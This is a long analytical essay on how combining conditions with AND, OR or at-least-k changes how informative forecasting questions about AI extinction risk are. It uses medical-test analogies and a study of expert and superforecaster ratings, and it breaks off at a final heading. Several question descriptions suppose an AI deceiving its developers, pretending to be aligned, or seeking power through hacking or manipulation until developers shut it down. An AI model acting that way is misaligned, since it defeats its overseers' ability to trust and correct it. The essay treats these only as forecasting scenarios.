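Most of the examples so far have assumed that the conditions are independent given U. Doctors who combine medical tests know that this assumption is often wrong. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* that requiring two positive results usually makes a positive diagnosis more reliable and a negative one less reliable. But this can fail when the tests' results are strongly correlated and the strength of the correlation differs between sick and healthy people.

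Suppose the two equal indicators each still appear in 60% of dangerous futures and 20% of safe ones, but in safe futures they always appear together, perhaps because a wave of alarm about AI produces both reports of accidents and pessimism among experts. In dangerous futures they remain independent. A yes to the AND question now comes in 36 dangerous futures and 180 safe ones, so it raises P(U) to only 16.7%, less than the 25% from either indicator alone, and the POM is 1.9%. If the indicators instead always appear together in dangerous futures and are independent in safe ones, a yes raises P(U) to 62.5%, and the POM is 30%. A question writer who knew only how often each indicator appears in dangerous and safe futures could not tell these two situations apart.

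*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes that the sensitivity of an AND rule can't fall below the sum of the two conditions' sensitivities minus 1. If two conditions each appear in 90% of dangerous futures, they must appear together in at least 80% of them. If each appears in 60%, the minimum is only 20%.

Fanshawe and colleagues report results for 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test was positive for 9 of the 10 patients with cancer and 129 of the 1,299 without it. Both tests were positive for 8 patients with cancer and 63 without. If false positives on the two tests had been independent, only about 11 patients without cancer would have tested positive twice. The chance of cancer was 6.5% after a positive first test and 11% after two positives, but a doctor who assumed independence would have expected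 about 40% after two. The percentages are rough because only ten patients had cancer, but there were clearly more double false positives than independence would predict.

Two conditions in an AI question can have correlated errors even when they use different tests. Two surveys may reach many of the same experts, and two measures of economic growth may both reflect the same boom. Multiplying the likelihood ratios as if the conditions were independent makes a yes look like stronger evidence than it is.

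### The argument for conjunctive questions

McCaslin and colleagues defend bundling in an appendix to *Conditional Trees*, under the heading "conjunctive uniqueness". They use "conjunctive" for any combination of conditions, including OR and exclusive OR, where exactly one condition must hold. In practice they mostly mean AND, which joins the parts in eight of the ten questions they list as combining different themes.

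They argue first from how conditions interact. Questions on forecasting platforms usually stick to one theme, and separate forecasts on two themes don't show whether their value together is "additive, synergistic, or antagonistic". An expert's choice to combine two conditions suggests that the relationship matters. Combinations also make up a large share of all possible questions, so ignoring them might mean missing many of the best. According to the appendix, most of the very best questions are probably combinations, since a good question can usually be made at least slightly better by combining it with another that contains independent information. AND in particular is supposed to turn several weak signals into a stronger one, if each signal is sensitive but not specific.

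The weakest part is the claim that a good question can usually be improved by combining it with another. The strong and weak indicators are a counterexample. The weak indicator contains independent information, but joining the two with AND cuts the POM by more than half, and by Kurkoski and Yagi's result no other yes-or-no combination would beat the strong indicator alone. The claim is true if "combining" means asking both questions and keeping both answers. The data processing inequality guarantees that this does no harm, which supports asking more questions but gives no reason to join them with AND.

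The advice about sensitive signals is much better, as we can see by comparing the two equal indicators from the start of this section with a pair that each appear in 90% of dangerous futures and 50% of safe ones.

| Each indicator appears in | One alone | AND | Separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of dangerous, 20% of safe futures | 10.3% | 13.0% | 19.6% |
| 90% of dangerous, 50% of safe futures | 10.3% | 18.8% | 20.2% |

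The indicators have the same POM individually, but AND keeps about two-thirds of the available information for the first pair and more than nine-tenths for the second. The sensitive indicators give many false alarms, which AND mostly removes, and few dangerous futures lack either of them. This is a milder version of the rule about necessary conditions. A question writer can apply this rule by asking how many disastrous futures would fail to meet each proposed condition. PV50 probably does badly by this standard, because a person who thinks AI could cause extinction by 2100 may well expect it to come without an accident of the right kind before 2050, or after one that investigators blame entirely on human error.

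AND also looks more attractive to forecasters who think U is unlikely. For the 60%/20% pair, AND raises the POM from 4.8% to 6.7% for a forecaster who puts P(U) at 0.1%, but only from 12.5% to 12.9% for one who puts it at 50%. The first forecaster already expects U not to happen, so a no would barely change their forecast, and only a yes that is very strong evidence would change it much.

The remark about synergy is correct, and it can be made exact. *Information-Theoretical Analysis of the Neural Code in the Rodent Temporal Lobe* uses a standard formula to test whether brain activity in rodents says more about running speed and direction together than about each separately. Applied to two indicators A and B, it is

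synergy = I(U; A, B) − I(U; A) − I(U; B) = I(A; B | U) − I(A; B)

If the indicators are independent given U, the first term on the right is zero, so synergy can't be positive. The separate POMs of the two equal indicators add up to 20.6%, but the pair is worth 19.6% because the indicators partly repeat each other. In the example where the danger came only from the combination, the separate POMs add up to 17.7% and the pair is worth 25.3%. An expert who insists on a combination may be describing this kind of danger, which ratings of the individual conditions would miss.

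Experts also add conditions because they are telling a story, and a more detailed story can feel more convincing even as it becomes less likely. McCaslin and colleagues report that their interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events rather than duller, more likely ones, and that their interview technique may have encouraged this.

They also suggest that leaving out conditions may make some questions more informative. Their example is CQ30, which asks only whether an extinction-level virus would be feasible and affordable to make. It doesn't require that anyone want to make one, a condition that forecasters might disagree about and many would think unlikely.

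## What happens when conditions are joined with OR or at-least-k

Adding a condition with OR can only turn noes into yeses. Take the two equal, independent indicators from the AND example, which each appear in 60% of dangerous futures and 20% of safe ones. If either is enough for a yes, 84 of the 100 dangerous futures and 324 of the 900 safe ones produce a yes. P(yes) is then 40.8%, compared with 24% for one indicator alone and 7.2% for AND. A yes raises P(U) from 10% to only 20.6%, compared with 25% for one indicator, but a no lowers it to 2.7% instead of 5.3%. The POM is 13.6%, slightly more than the 13.0% for AND.

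In general, for conditions that are independent given U,

s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) and f = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

odds of U after a no = odds before × (1 − s₁)/(1 − f₁) × (1 − s₂)/(1 − f₂)

After a no to an OR question, the forecaster knows that every condition failed, so the question loses information only when the answer is yes, the reverse of AND. In the example, each absent indicator halves the odds, so a no takes them from 1:9 to 1:36. With three indicators of the same quality, the POM is 13.4%, and with four it is 11.9%, because a yes becomes more common and less informative. With four, 63% of futures get a yes, which raises P(U) only to 15.5%.

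Medical tests usually behave this way too. *Spine Fragility Fracture Prediction Using TBS and BMD in Postmenopausal Women* combined two bone measurements in a group where 8.7% of the women had a fracture. At least one measurement was abnormal in 62% of all the women. The chance of a fracture was 12.7% for those women and 2.1% for the rest, which works out to a POM of about 7%.

The pattern can fail when tests overlap. In the bowel cancer data from Fanshawe and colleagues, the second stool test caught no cancer that the first had missed, so two negatives were no more reassuring than one. The second test also added 48 false alarms, which lowered the chance of cancer after a positive result from 6.5% with the first test alone to 4.8% when a positive on either test counted.

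### The easiest condition decides the answer

Suppose a writer starts with the earlier strong indicator, which holds in 60% of dangerous futures and 10% of safe ones. The writer worries about missing something and adds an easy condition, which holds in 80% of dangerous futures and 70% of safe ones.

| Question | P(yes) | P(U) after yes | P(U) after no | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong indicator alone | 15% | 40% | 4.7% | 19.3% |
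| Easy condition alone | 71% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| Strong OR easy | 74.9% | 12.3% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Separate answers | | | | 19.9% |

The easy condition holds in 710 of the 749 futures where the answer is yes, so the strong indicator changes the answer in only 39. The question is now mainly about the easy condition, and most of the information is lost.

A condition unrelated to the danger does similar damage if it often holds. If it holds with probability r, OR leaves at most a fraction 1 − r of the original information, because the strong indicator can affect the answer only when the unrelated condition fails. Under AND the limit was r, so unrelated conditions did the most damage when they rarely held.

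Medical researchers know this problem from *composite endpoints*, which count a patient as soon as any one of several events happens. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* gives the example of the DREAM trial, which tested whether the drug rosiglitazone prevented diabetes or death. Diabetes was the more common event, and the drop in diabetes cases accounted for most of the improvement in the composite. A reader who saw only the headline result could easily think the drug had saved lives.

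### A yes does not say which condition was met

In 599 of the 749 futures where "strong OR easy" is true, only the easy condition holds. P(U) in those futures is 5.3%, about half the forecaster's starting estimate. In the other 150, the strong indicator appears and P(U) is 40%. A forecaster who hears only "yes" has to use 12.3% for both groups. In four out of five of these futures, the forecaster therefore raises their estimate slightly when the full answers would have lowered it.

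Joining conditions with OR can make two very different results look identical. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* describes two hypothetical trials in which treatment fails if a patient's suicidal thoughts don't decrease or if they lead to hospitalization. Both trials have a failure rate of 15%. In one, 95% of the failures are patients whose thoughts didn't decrease, and in the other, 95% are patients who were hospitalized. Nobody would call these treatments equally effective, but the composite failure rate doesn't distinguish them.

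Not knowing which condition was met matters less if the conditions have similar implications. For example, if an OR question covers two equally deadly kinds of cyberattack, most forecasters could do without knowing which kind occurred.

### Conditions that cancel out

An OR question loses the most information when one condition is alarming and the other is reassuring. Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of dangerous futures and 20% of safe ones, and a reassuring sign appears in 20% of dangerous futures and 60% of safe ones. Separate questions about the two signs have POMs of 10.3% and 9.3%, and their answers together give 18.9%. But at least one of the signs appears in 68% of both dangerous and safe futures, so the OR question has a POM of zero.

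Joining the signs with AND doesn't help either, because they appear together in 12% of each group. Reversing the reassuring sign before combining them fixes this. A question that requires the warning sign AND the absence of the reassuring one has a POM of 14.4%.

Effects rarely cancel out so exactly in real cases, but *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* describes a partial example from the SYNTAX trial, which compared bypass surgery with stents for heart disease. The composite was death, stroke, heart attack or a repeat procedure. Within a year, 12.4% of surgery patients and 17.8% of stent patients had at least one of these, so surgery looked better. But stent patients had about a quarter as many strokes and more than twice as many repeat procedures. A patient who feared a stroke most might reasonably have chosen stents, even though they did worse on the composite. Because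 of cases like this, *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* repeats the standard advice to report each component separately alongside the composite.

### De Morgan's rule

A question can contain the word "all" and still behave like an OR question. *De Morgan's rule*, a basic law of logic, explains why:

not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)

If it is false that a car is both cheap and safe, then it is expensive, or dangerous, or both.

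CX70, from the conditional trees study, gets a yes if no AI system meets all of four conditions by 2070. The system must score highly on a broad set of exam questions, program well, do well on the best available alignment tests, and convince leading safety researchers that it is aligned and not just pretending to be. Failing any one condition rules a system out, so each extra requirement makes a yes more likely, which is how OR behaves. McCaslin and colleagues list CX70 under AND, which fairly describes what the system must do, but a forecaster should expect a yes to be common and ambiguous.

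The answer is even more ambiguous than a list of failures, because different systems can fail in different ways. Some systems might be very capable but trusted by nobody, while others are trusted but can't program. Each condition would then have been met by at least one system, and the answer would still be yes.

CX70 can also combine failures that have opposite implications. If no system can pass the exam by 2070, AI has stalled, and many forecasters would be relieved. If capable systems exist but the researchers don't trust them, the same forecasters would be alarmed. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on the exam, according to the question's notes. AI has improved so much since then that a stall below the required level looks unlikely. A yes would now mostly reflect the conditions about alignment, which makes the answer easier to interpret.

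### Separate routes to the same danger

De Morgan's rule also turns results about AND into results about OR. AND loses nothing when each condition is necessary for U. Swapping presence with absence and yes with no shows that OR loses nothing when each condition is *sufficient* for U, meaning that the condition never holds in a safe future. Any yes then implies U, whichever condition caused it.

Hardly any event before 2050 would guarantee extinction by 2100, so a weaker version of the rule is more useful. OR loses little information if the conditions are separate routes to the same danger and each is a strong sign on its own. Suppose each of two indicators appears in 30% of dangerous futures and 3.5% of safe ones, and they never appear together. Asking about one indicator alone has a POM of 10.3%. Asking whether either appears has a POM of 23.8%, and so does asking about each separately,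 because P(U) is 49% whichever indicator appears.

The next table instead assumes that the two indicators are independent given U, so they sometimes appear together. All three kinds of indicator are equally informative on their own.

| Each indicator appears in | One alone | AND | OR | Separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of dangerous, 50% of safe futures | 10.3% | 18.8% | 7.0% | 20.2% |
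| 60% of dangerous, 20% of safe futures | 10.3% | 13.0% | 13.6% | 19.6% |
| 30% of dangerous, 3.5% of safe futures | 10.3% | 5.5% | 17.8% | 19.2% |

Sensitive indicators are suited to AND, while OR works for indicators that give few false alarms but miss most dangers. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend OR in this second case, where a strong signal "doesn't on its own capture enough relevant scenarios".

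False alarms add up under OR. As *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes, the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the separate rates. Two conditions that each appear in 3.5% of safe futures can produce false alarms in at most 7% of them, which is tolerable. If each appears in 40%, the combined rate could be as high as 80%.

A question writer can test an OR question by imagining each condition as the only one met. If forecasters would be about equally alarmed by each, OR is probably safe. The expert's original version of HN50, a weapons breach OR a pandemic virus, passes fairly well because these are different paths to mass death and either would be frightening on its own.

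### At least two of three

With three conditions, a question can require at least two, which is a compromise between AND and OR. Three of the 60%/20% indicators, all independent given U, divide the 1,000 futures as follows.

| Indicators present | Dangerous futures | Safe futures | Likelihood ratio | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 460.8 | 0.125 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 28.8 | 345.6 | 0.75 | 7.7% |
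| 2 | 43.2 | 86.4 | 4.5 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 21.6 | 7.2 | 27 | 75% |

A rule that counts indicators can divide this table in three places.

| Rule | P(yes) | P(U) after yes | P(U) after no | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three (AND) | 2.9% | 75% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| At least two | 15.8% | 40.9% | 4.2% | 22.1% |
| Any one (OR) | 53.3% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| Separate answers | | | | 28.0% |

An at-least-two condition keeps almost four-fifths of the available information, while AND and OR each keep less than half. It keeps more because it separates reassuring results, which lower P(U), from alarming ones, which raise it. When only one of the three indicators appears, the two absences outweigh it and P(U) falls from 10% to 7.7%, but when two appear, P(U) rises.

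An OR question groups mildly good news with bad. In 70% of the futures where the answer is yes, only one indicator has appeared, and the forecaster should be less worried than before. With an AND question, the answer is no even in futures with two indicators, where P(U) is 33%, so bad news is counted as good. An at-least-two question loses only a little information after either answer, because the futures in each group are fairly similar.

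The advantage doesn't depend much on the starting probability. For a forecaster who puts P(U) at 0.1%, at-least-two has a POM of 10.8%, compared with 6.6% for AND and 6.0% for OR. With four indicators and P(U) at 10%, at-least-two gives 25.9% and at-least-three 23.8%, out of a possible 35.5%.

Asking how many of the three indicators appeared would keep the full 28.0%, because which ones appeared doesn't matter when the indicators are equally good and independent.

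### When indicators overlap or differ in strength

Engineers use the same rules when several sensors each report yes or no to a central receiver. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) treats AND, OR and majority voting as one counting rule with different thresholds. Counting the yes reports is the best method if the sensors are equally reliable and independent given the truth. Otherwise it is only a convenient shortcut, and the middle rule can perform worse than AND or OR. The table below gives the POM of each rule after various changes to the three indicators.

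| Three indicators | All three | At least two | Any one | Separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 11.2% | 22.1% | 13.4% | 28.0% |
| Two always agree, the third is independent | 13.0% | 10.3% | 13.6% | 19.6% |
| In safe futures, all appear together or not at all | 0.0% | 12.7% | 34.7% | 67.6% |
| One is much stronger (80% of dangerous, 5% of safe) | 19.6% | 38.5% | 21.9% | 55.6% |

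If two of three indicators always agree, at-least-two becomes the worst rule, because the answer always matches that pair and the third indicator has no effect. The question then depends on what is effectively one indicator. Something like this could happen to ZZ27b, a conditional trees question about progress in interpretability that requires any two of three conditions. Panels of interpretability experts can decide two of the three. If the same optimists sat on both panels, their opinion would be enough for a yes.

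OR does best when false alarms always trigger all three indicators together, because accepting any of them then gives no more false alarms than relying on a single indicator. The separate answers are worth far more still, because only a dangerous future would produce one or two indicators without the rest.

The best threshold can also change over time. *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments* (2009) points out that the correlation between mobile sensors changes as they move, and that the threshold should adapt. The threshold in a forecasting question can't adapt, because the question's writers fix the criteria years in advance.

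When one indicator is much stronger than the others, at-least-two still has a higher POM than AND or OR, but the strong indicator alone has the highest, at 45.5%. For independent sensors of unequal quality, Abdelkader and colleagues weight the reports instead of counting them. The receiver adds up the logarithms of the sensors' likelihood ratios, using s/f for a yes and (1 − s)/(1 − f) for a no, and compares the total with a threshold. Changing the strong indicator from no to yes moves this total about 2.4 times as far as changing one of the others, so it can outweigh the other two combined.

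## What the conditional trees study found

Real questions are messier than the invented indicators used to show how AND and OR can affect information. The conditional trees study is useful here because two groups of forecasters gave numbers for 13 questions with very different logical forms. However, it wasn't designed to compare AND with OR, and its samples are very small.

### From interviews to ratings

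McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Thirteen of the experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%. Each interviewee gave a starting estimate, brainstormed events that might happen by a nearer date and would change it a lot, and picked the best one. They usually then repeated this for two later dates. An event had to be at least 10% likely in the interviewee's judgment, and there was a $1,000 prize for producing one of the most valuable questions. The interview script included the line "If you want, you can combine more than one", which may explain some of the bundles.

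The resulting 75 questions were too many to rate carefully, so eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and five people who knew the worried experts' views well stood in for the experts. The researchers used these quick answers to choose most of the questions for a slower survey, in which the same superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. They rated 13 of the 75. Eleven experts also took part, but each saw only three or six questions, so no question had more than six expert answers. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%.

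The quick ratings were not a very good filter. As a check, the researchers included a random question from the bottom half of those ratings, EX30, about AI buying goods and services. The experts ranked it second among the questions with a 2030 deadline, so there could easily be better questions among the 62 that nobody rated carefully.

The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with a deadline around 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than those from the platforms (p = .025). Among questions with later deadlines, they were eleven times more informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Without one superforecaster's very high score for a single question, CX30, the figure for the 2030 questions would fall from nine times to roughly six.

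The platform questions mostly stick to one theme, so a bundled question can evidently beat simpler ones. But several platform questions were about chess, films and robot soccer, and their writers weren't looking for indicators of extinction. The comparison is therefore decent evidence for interviewing experts but very weak evidence for joining conditions.

### The scores by logical form

The table sorts the 13 questions by how they combine their conditions. "SF" stands for superforecasters and "RR" for relative risk. All figures are group averages, and the experts did not rate CX50 or HB30.

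| Form | Question | SF P(yes) | SF RR | SF POM | Expert P(yes) | Expert RR | Expert POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | CX50: AI kills over a million people and the response fails | 6% | 23 | 6.34% | | | |
| AND | CQ30: extinction-level pathogens are feasible and cheap | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
| AND | VL70: alignment is hard and politicians pay little attention | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
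| AND with an OR inside | ZA50: developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| OR | CX30: AI locks people out of administrative life | 16% | 13 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| OR | ZD30: an AI behaves deceptively | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| OR | EX50: AI does executives' jobs, or research productivity soars | 21% | 1.3 | 0.26% | 46% | 1.2 | 1.12% |
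| OR | HS50: social institutions decline | 31% | 1.0 | 0.26% | 43% | 0.9 | 0.25% |
| OR | EX30: AI buys goods and services by itself | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% | 54% | 1.6 | 0.98% |
| OR with an AND inside | HB30: AI is involved in nuclear weapons | 18% | 1.5 | 0.68% | | | |
| OR with ANDs inside | NG30: an AI arms race has no clear winner | 39% | 1.0 | 0.26% | 38% | 1.1 | 0.37% |
| Negated AND | CX70: no aligned AGI exists | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |
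| One measure | VL30: deep-learning revenue keeps doubling | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.64% |

Even VL30, the "one measure" question, contains implicit AND and OR conditions. Revenue must double over every two-year period between 2023 and 2030, which is an AND, and a report from any one of four market research firms is enough, which is an OR.

The AND questions scored higher on average than the OR questions, but the individual questions give several reasons to distrust these averages. For the superforecasters, the four AND questions average 2.5% of the maximum and the seven OR questions 0.9%. For the experts, the averages are 4.5% and 0.8%, although their highest-scoring question was the negated AND, which behaves like an OR.

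### Two questions from one expert

CX30 and CX50 came from the same expert, and both prompts required that AI does serious harm AND the response is insufficient. For CX30, the expert imagined AI shutting many people out of an administrative domain, for example by blacklisting them, while the authorities offered poor workarounds or "security theater". The writers dropped the condition about the response and turned the harm into five alternatives joined by OR, such as frozen assets and blocked votes.

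CX50 still includes the world's response as a condition. For the question to resolve yes by 2050, AI must cause more than a million deaths within a year, and a panel must judge that nobody nominally in control of the relevant decisions intended them. Within two years, a panel must also judge that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster over the next three years by less than 10%.

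The superforecasters rated CX50 as less likely than CX30 (6% against 16%), more alarming, and more informative. An extra AND condition can produce this pattern, but a million deaths would be rarer and more alarming than a million frozen bank accounts however the criteria were combined. We can therefore learn little about the effect of the extra condition from this pattern.

No one person could consistently hold the average views on CX30. Someone who gives a yes a 16% chance can multiply their risk estimate by at most 1/0.16, or about 6, but the average relative risk is 13. The superforecaster in the earlier worked example raised that average by giving CX30 only a 0.5% chance of a yes but multiplying the risk by 100 if it happened. The other seven gave a yes an average chance of 18% and an average relative risk of about 1, and three of them would not have changed their estimate at all. Their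 average POM works out to only about 0.5%. One superforecaster's strong opinion also caused CX50's high score.

The condition that the writers dropped from CX30 could matter a lot. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the study online, a reader, Will Aldred, asked why experts were so confident that a warning shot would mean more risk. A warning shot might show that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments and companies into taking the danger seriously. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that losing access to administrative services might not provoke the kind of reaction that reduces risk.

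In an invented example, a worried expert puts the risk of extinction at 17% and the chance of a warning shot at 30%. The response to a warning shot is equally likely to be good, which would lower the risk to 10%, or poor, which would raise it to 40%. Asking only about the warning shot has a POM of 2.0%. Asking about a warning shot AND a poor response has a POM of 6.0%, almost as much as the 6.2% from separate answers. The combined question keeps most of the information because both ways of getting a no lower the risk, to 10% after a good response and to about 14% if there is no warning shot.

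For someone with these beliefs, the expert's original AND was a good idea, and removing the response condition to simplify the question lost two-thirds of the information. Someone who expects a poor response to almost any warning shot would lose very little by removing it.

It is hard to tell which kind of person the experts were. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked a similar group about two AI disasters with a growing number of deaths. The group's median estimate of existential risk started at 25%. If the answer to the question was yes, the estimate rose to 37% in the version people spent about ten minutes on, and fell to 17% in the version they studied for about an hour.

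### AND conditions that add little

For a yes to CQ30, at least 60% of an expert panel must agree that an extinction-level pathogen is feasible, and at least 30% must agree that it would be cheap to make. A pathogen has to be feasible to be cheap to make, so any panelist who accepts the second statement should also accept the first. The conditions are therefore nested for each panelist, but only nearly nested for the panel as a whole. If 35% accepted both statements and everyone else rejected both, the panel would meet the second condition but not the first.

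Nearly nested conditions are among the safest to join with AND, and the superforecasters' ratings are at least compatible with that. They gave CQ30 a 39% chance, and it was the 2030 question they most agreed was informative. No person's score for it was above 5.2%, so its average of 1.37% doesn't depend on one very high score.

The experts, by contrast, gave an average relative risk of 0.8, which means that hearing about cheap, feasible doomsday pathogens would make them slightly less worried about AI. The study gives no reason for this. Perhaps they were thinking of extinction from a pathogen unrelated to AI, which would leave fewer people for AI to kill, but with five respondents the result could be noise.

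VL70 also has fewer working conditions than it seems to. The expert described a world with enormous AI revenue, difficult alignment, inattentive politicians and strong competition from outside the US and Europe. The writers dropped the competition and used as a starting point the world having spent a total of $1 trillion on computing for machine learning. Within three years of that, more than half of an expert panel must strongly agree that alignment looks difficult and that most economically useful systems would be dangerous. The remaining condition fails if, in any year of that period, the US Congress mentions AI safety and alignment about as often as it mentioned Covid and pandemics in 2021.

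That is a very high bar for political attention. Congress could hold regular hearings on AI safety, pass a law about it, and still discuss it far less than it discussed Covid during the pandemic. The condition on politicians would then hold even though the expert's fear had not come true. If the condition nearly always holds, the question loses almost no information by including it, but the condition doesn't distinguish attentive politicians from inattentive ones. A yes to VL70 mostly reflects the panel's view of alignment.

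This may help explain why the groups reacted so differently. The experts said a yes would multiply their risk estimate by 4.2 on average, while the superforecasters said only 1.3. Pessimism among alignment specialists is more frightening to people who already trust those specialists than to forecasters who have heard it for years and still put the risk below 1%. The experts' average is again unreliable, though. When the researchers adjusted for some people generally giving higher scores than others, VL70 fell from second place to eighth among the 13 questions in the main survey, two of which came from the platforms.

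### OR questions with an easy way out

The expert behind NG30 imagined an arms race in which everyone thinks the winner will take all and no one has a clear lead. The answer is yes if either of two sets of conditions is met by 2030. In the first set, which concerns governments, the US and China must each spend at least 0.5% of GDP on AI research over two years, the rate of their joint AI publications must halve, and the smaller economy must be at least 70% as large as the bigger one. In the second, which concerns the private sector, investment in AI must reach 0.5% of world output, and the second most valuable technology company must be worth at least 70% as much as the first.

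An investment boom with two companies of similar value satisfies the private route without a race, even if the companies cooperate on safety and sell each other chips. A yes could mean that two superpowers are racing to build dangerous systems, or that the stock market is doing well. Both groups gave NG30 a chance of nearly 40%, and both had an average relative risk of about 1. Each AND makes its own route harder to satisfy, but an OR at the top means that satisfying the easiest route is enough for a yes.

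ZD30 has a similar problem. The expert's prompt described a deployed AI doing something bad or deceptive, followed by a fault analysis showing that it wasn't a mistake. Any of these is enough for a yes by 2030:

1. An AI from one of the top three labs does something its designers did not intend, and an official inquiry finds that it deceived its developers or deployers, or may have done.
2. An AI from one of those labs does at least $10,000 of unintended damage, and a panel concludes that it was hiding its plans from people or deceiving them about its plans.
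3. A top lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems engaged in deception, intentional misrepresentation or something equivalent.

The last condition is by far the easiest to meet, because it doesn't require damage, an inquiry or even a deployed system. McCaslin and colleagues summarize ZD30 as being about what people conclude after "a costly incident", but only the second condition requires one.

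Suppose a top lab reports that one of its most advanced models lied to its testers in a safety exercise, and that nobody was harmed. That report alone would be enough for a yes on ZD30.

The superforecasters gave ZD30 a 32% chance, and on average they expected a yes to multiply their risk estimate by 3.2. It is unclear how much of that increase they should apply after such a report. Someone who had pictured a deployed AI deceiving its own developers and causing real damage would not have seen that event. The report might justify some update, but the factor for ZD30 has to cover several possible events, and this would be one of the milder ones.

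ZA50 handles easy conditions better. Any one of seven kinds of power-seeking behavior, such as hacking, opening a bank account or trying to manipulate people, meets its OR condition, and several are easy to imagine in a harmless test. But a yes also requires developers to try to disable or destroy the system, which must have cost at least $5 million to build. Companies don't usually scrap expensive products over trivial incidents, so this added AND condition rules out many of the false alarms that the OR condition would allow. Among the later questions, ZA50 most consistently kept its high ranking by the superforecasters when the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers.

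### The same yes with opposite meanings

CX70, a third question from the expert behind CX30 and CX50, resolves yes if no AI system is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned by 2070. On average, a yes would lower the superforecasters' estimates (relative risk 0.8) and raise the experts' (relative risk 1.5). McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a yes to mean there was probably no AGI of any kind.

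The groups can disagree about the direction even if they agree about how much alignment matters. Suppose a skeptic and a worried expert both think AGI is five times as dangerous if nobody has shown it to be aligned, and both treat a world without AGI as safe.

| | Skeptic | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no AGI by 2070 | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of AGI, none shown to be aligned | 4% | 41% |
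| Chance of aligned AGI | 66% | 54% |
| Risk with AGI, none shown to be aligned | 1% | 30% |
| Risk with aligned AGI | 0.2% | 6% |
| P(yes) | 34% | 46% |
| P(U) before the answer | 0.17% | 15.5% |
| P(U) after a yes | 0.12% | 26.7% |

The chances of a yes match the two groups' averages, and the other inputs are invented. Worlds without AGI account for 88% of the skeptic's yes answers and 11% of the worried expert's. The skeptic would be alarmed by unaligned AGI but barely expects it, so the skeptic mainly learns from the answer whether AGI exists.

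This makes CX70 a poor question for the skeptic and a good one for the expert, who already takes capable AI almost for granted. The expert considers the two capability conditions nearly settled, so the four-part question becomes mostly a question about alignment. That could be why the experts gave it the highest score in the study. Whether a bundle is ambiguous depends on which of its conditions the forecaster is still unsure about.

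The experts' average POM for CX70 was 14.7%, but a consistent forecaster who gave their average answers would have a POM of about 5%. POM rises faster than the size of the update, so a few people with strong views can pull up the average. Strong views in opposite directions would also partly cancel out in the average relative risk, while both would add to the average POM.

### Why the scores can't settle AND against OR

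The higher average for AND questions is fragile, since one person's change of mind can reorder the table. McCaslin and colleagues defend using means by arguing that an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid missing a good question, but sensitivity to outliers is a serious weakness when comparing logical forms.

None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. After correction for the number of comparisons, every pair of questions in the superforecasters' survey had a p-value of 1. The lowest p-value among the experts was 0.638, for the difference between CX70 and HS50.

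The ratings weren't very stable either. The superforecasters scored the questions quickly and then more carefully, about two months apart, and for questions with a 2030 deadline the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.03. Every superforecaster gave VL30 a POM of zero in the quick round, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the careful round. Some of this instability is due to people having only a minute to think. The correlation for later questions was 0.99, but this is probably mostly because CX50 scored high both times.

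Even if the ratings were perfectly stable, the AND and OR questions would be hard to compare because they also differ in subject and date. The AND questions include mass death, doomsday pathogens and a rogue AI that its owners have to destroy, while the OR questions include corporate purchasing and a fall in charitable giving by the rich. Three of the four AND questions have deadlines in 2050 or later, compared with two of the seven OR questions, and the experts found later questions much more informative in general (an average of 5.9% against 0.63%, p = .043).

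The AND questions also reflect a selection effect, because some conditions had been removed before the questions reached the forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues say they sometimes adjusted questions to make a yes more likely, and that this usually simplified them by removing conditions. If the writers had kept every condition the experts mentioned, the average AND question might have scored much worse, or it might have scored better if some of the discarded conditions were like the insufficient response in CX30.

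A proper test would give the same forecasters the same conditions in different forms, such as CX50 with and without the failed response, but the study has no such pair. The closest thing is CQ30, whose first version was unfinished. The writers had left blanks for how contagious and deadly the virus must be, and the condition about cost was only a note in brackets. The average score fell from 7.84% for that draft to 1.37% for the final version, and one superforecaster went from 43% to 1.2%. But people had far more time for the second version, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording. It also can't show the effect of AND, because both versions were ANDs.

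### The ARC Evals question

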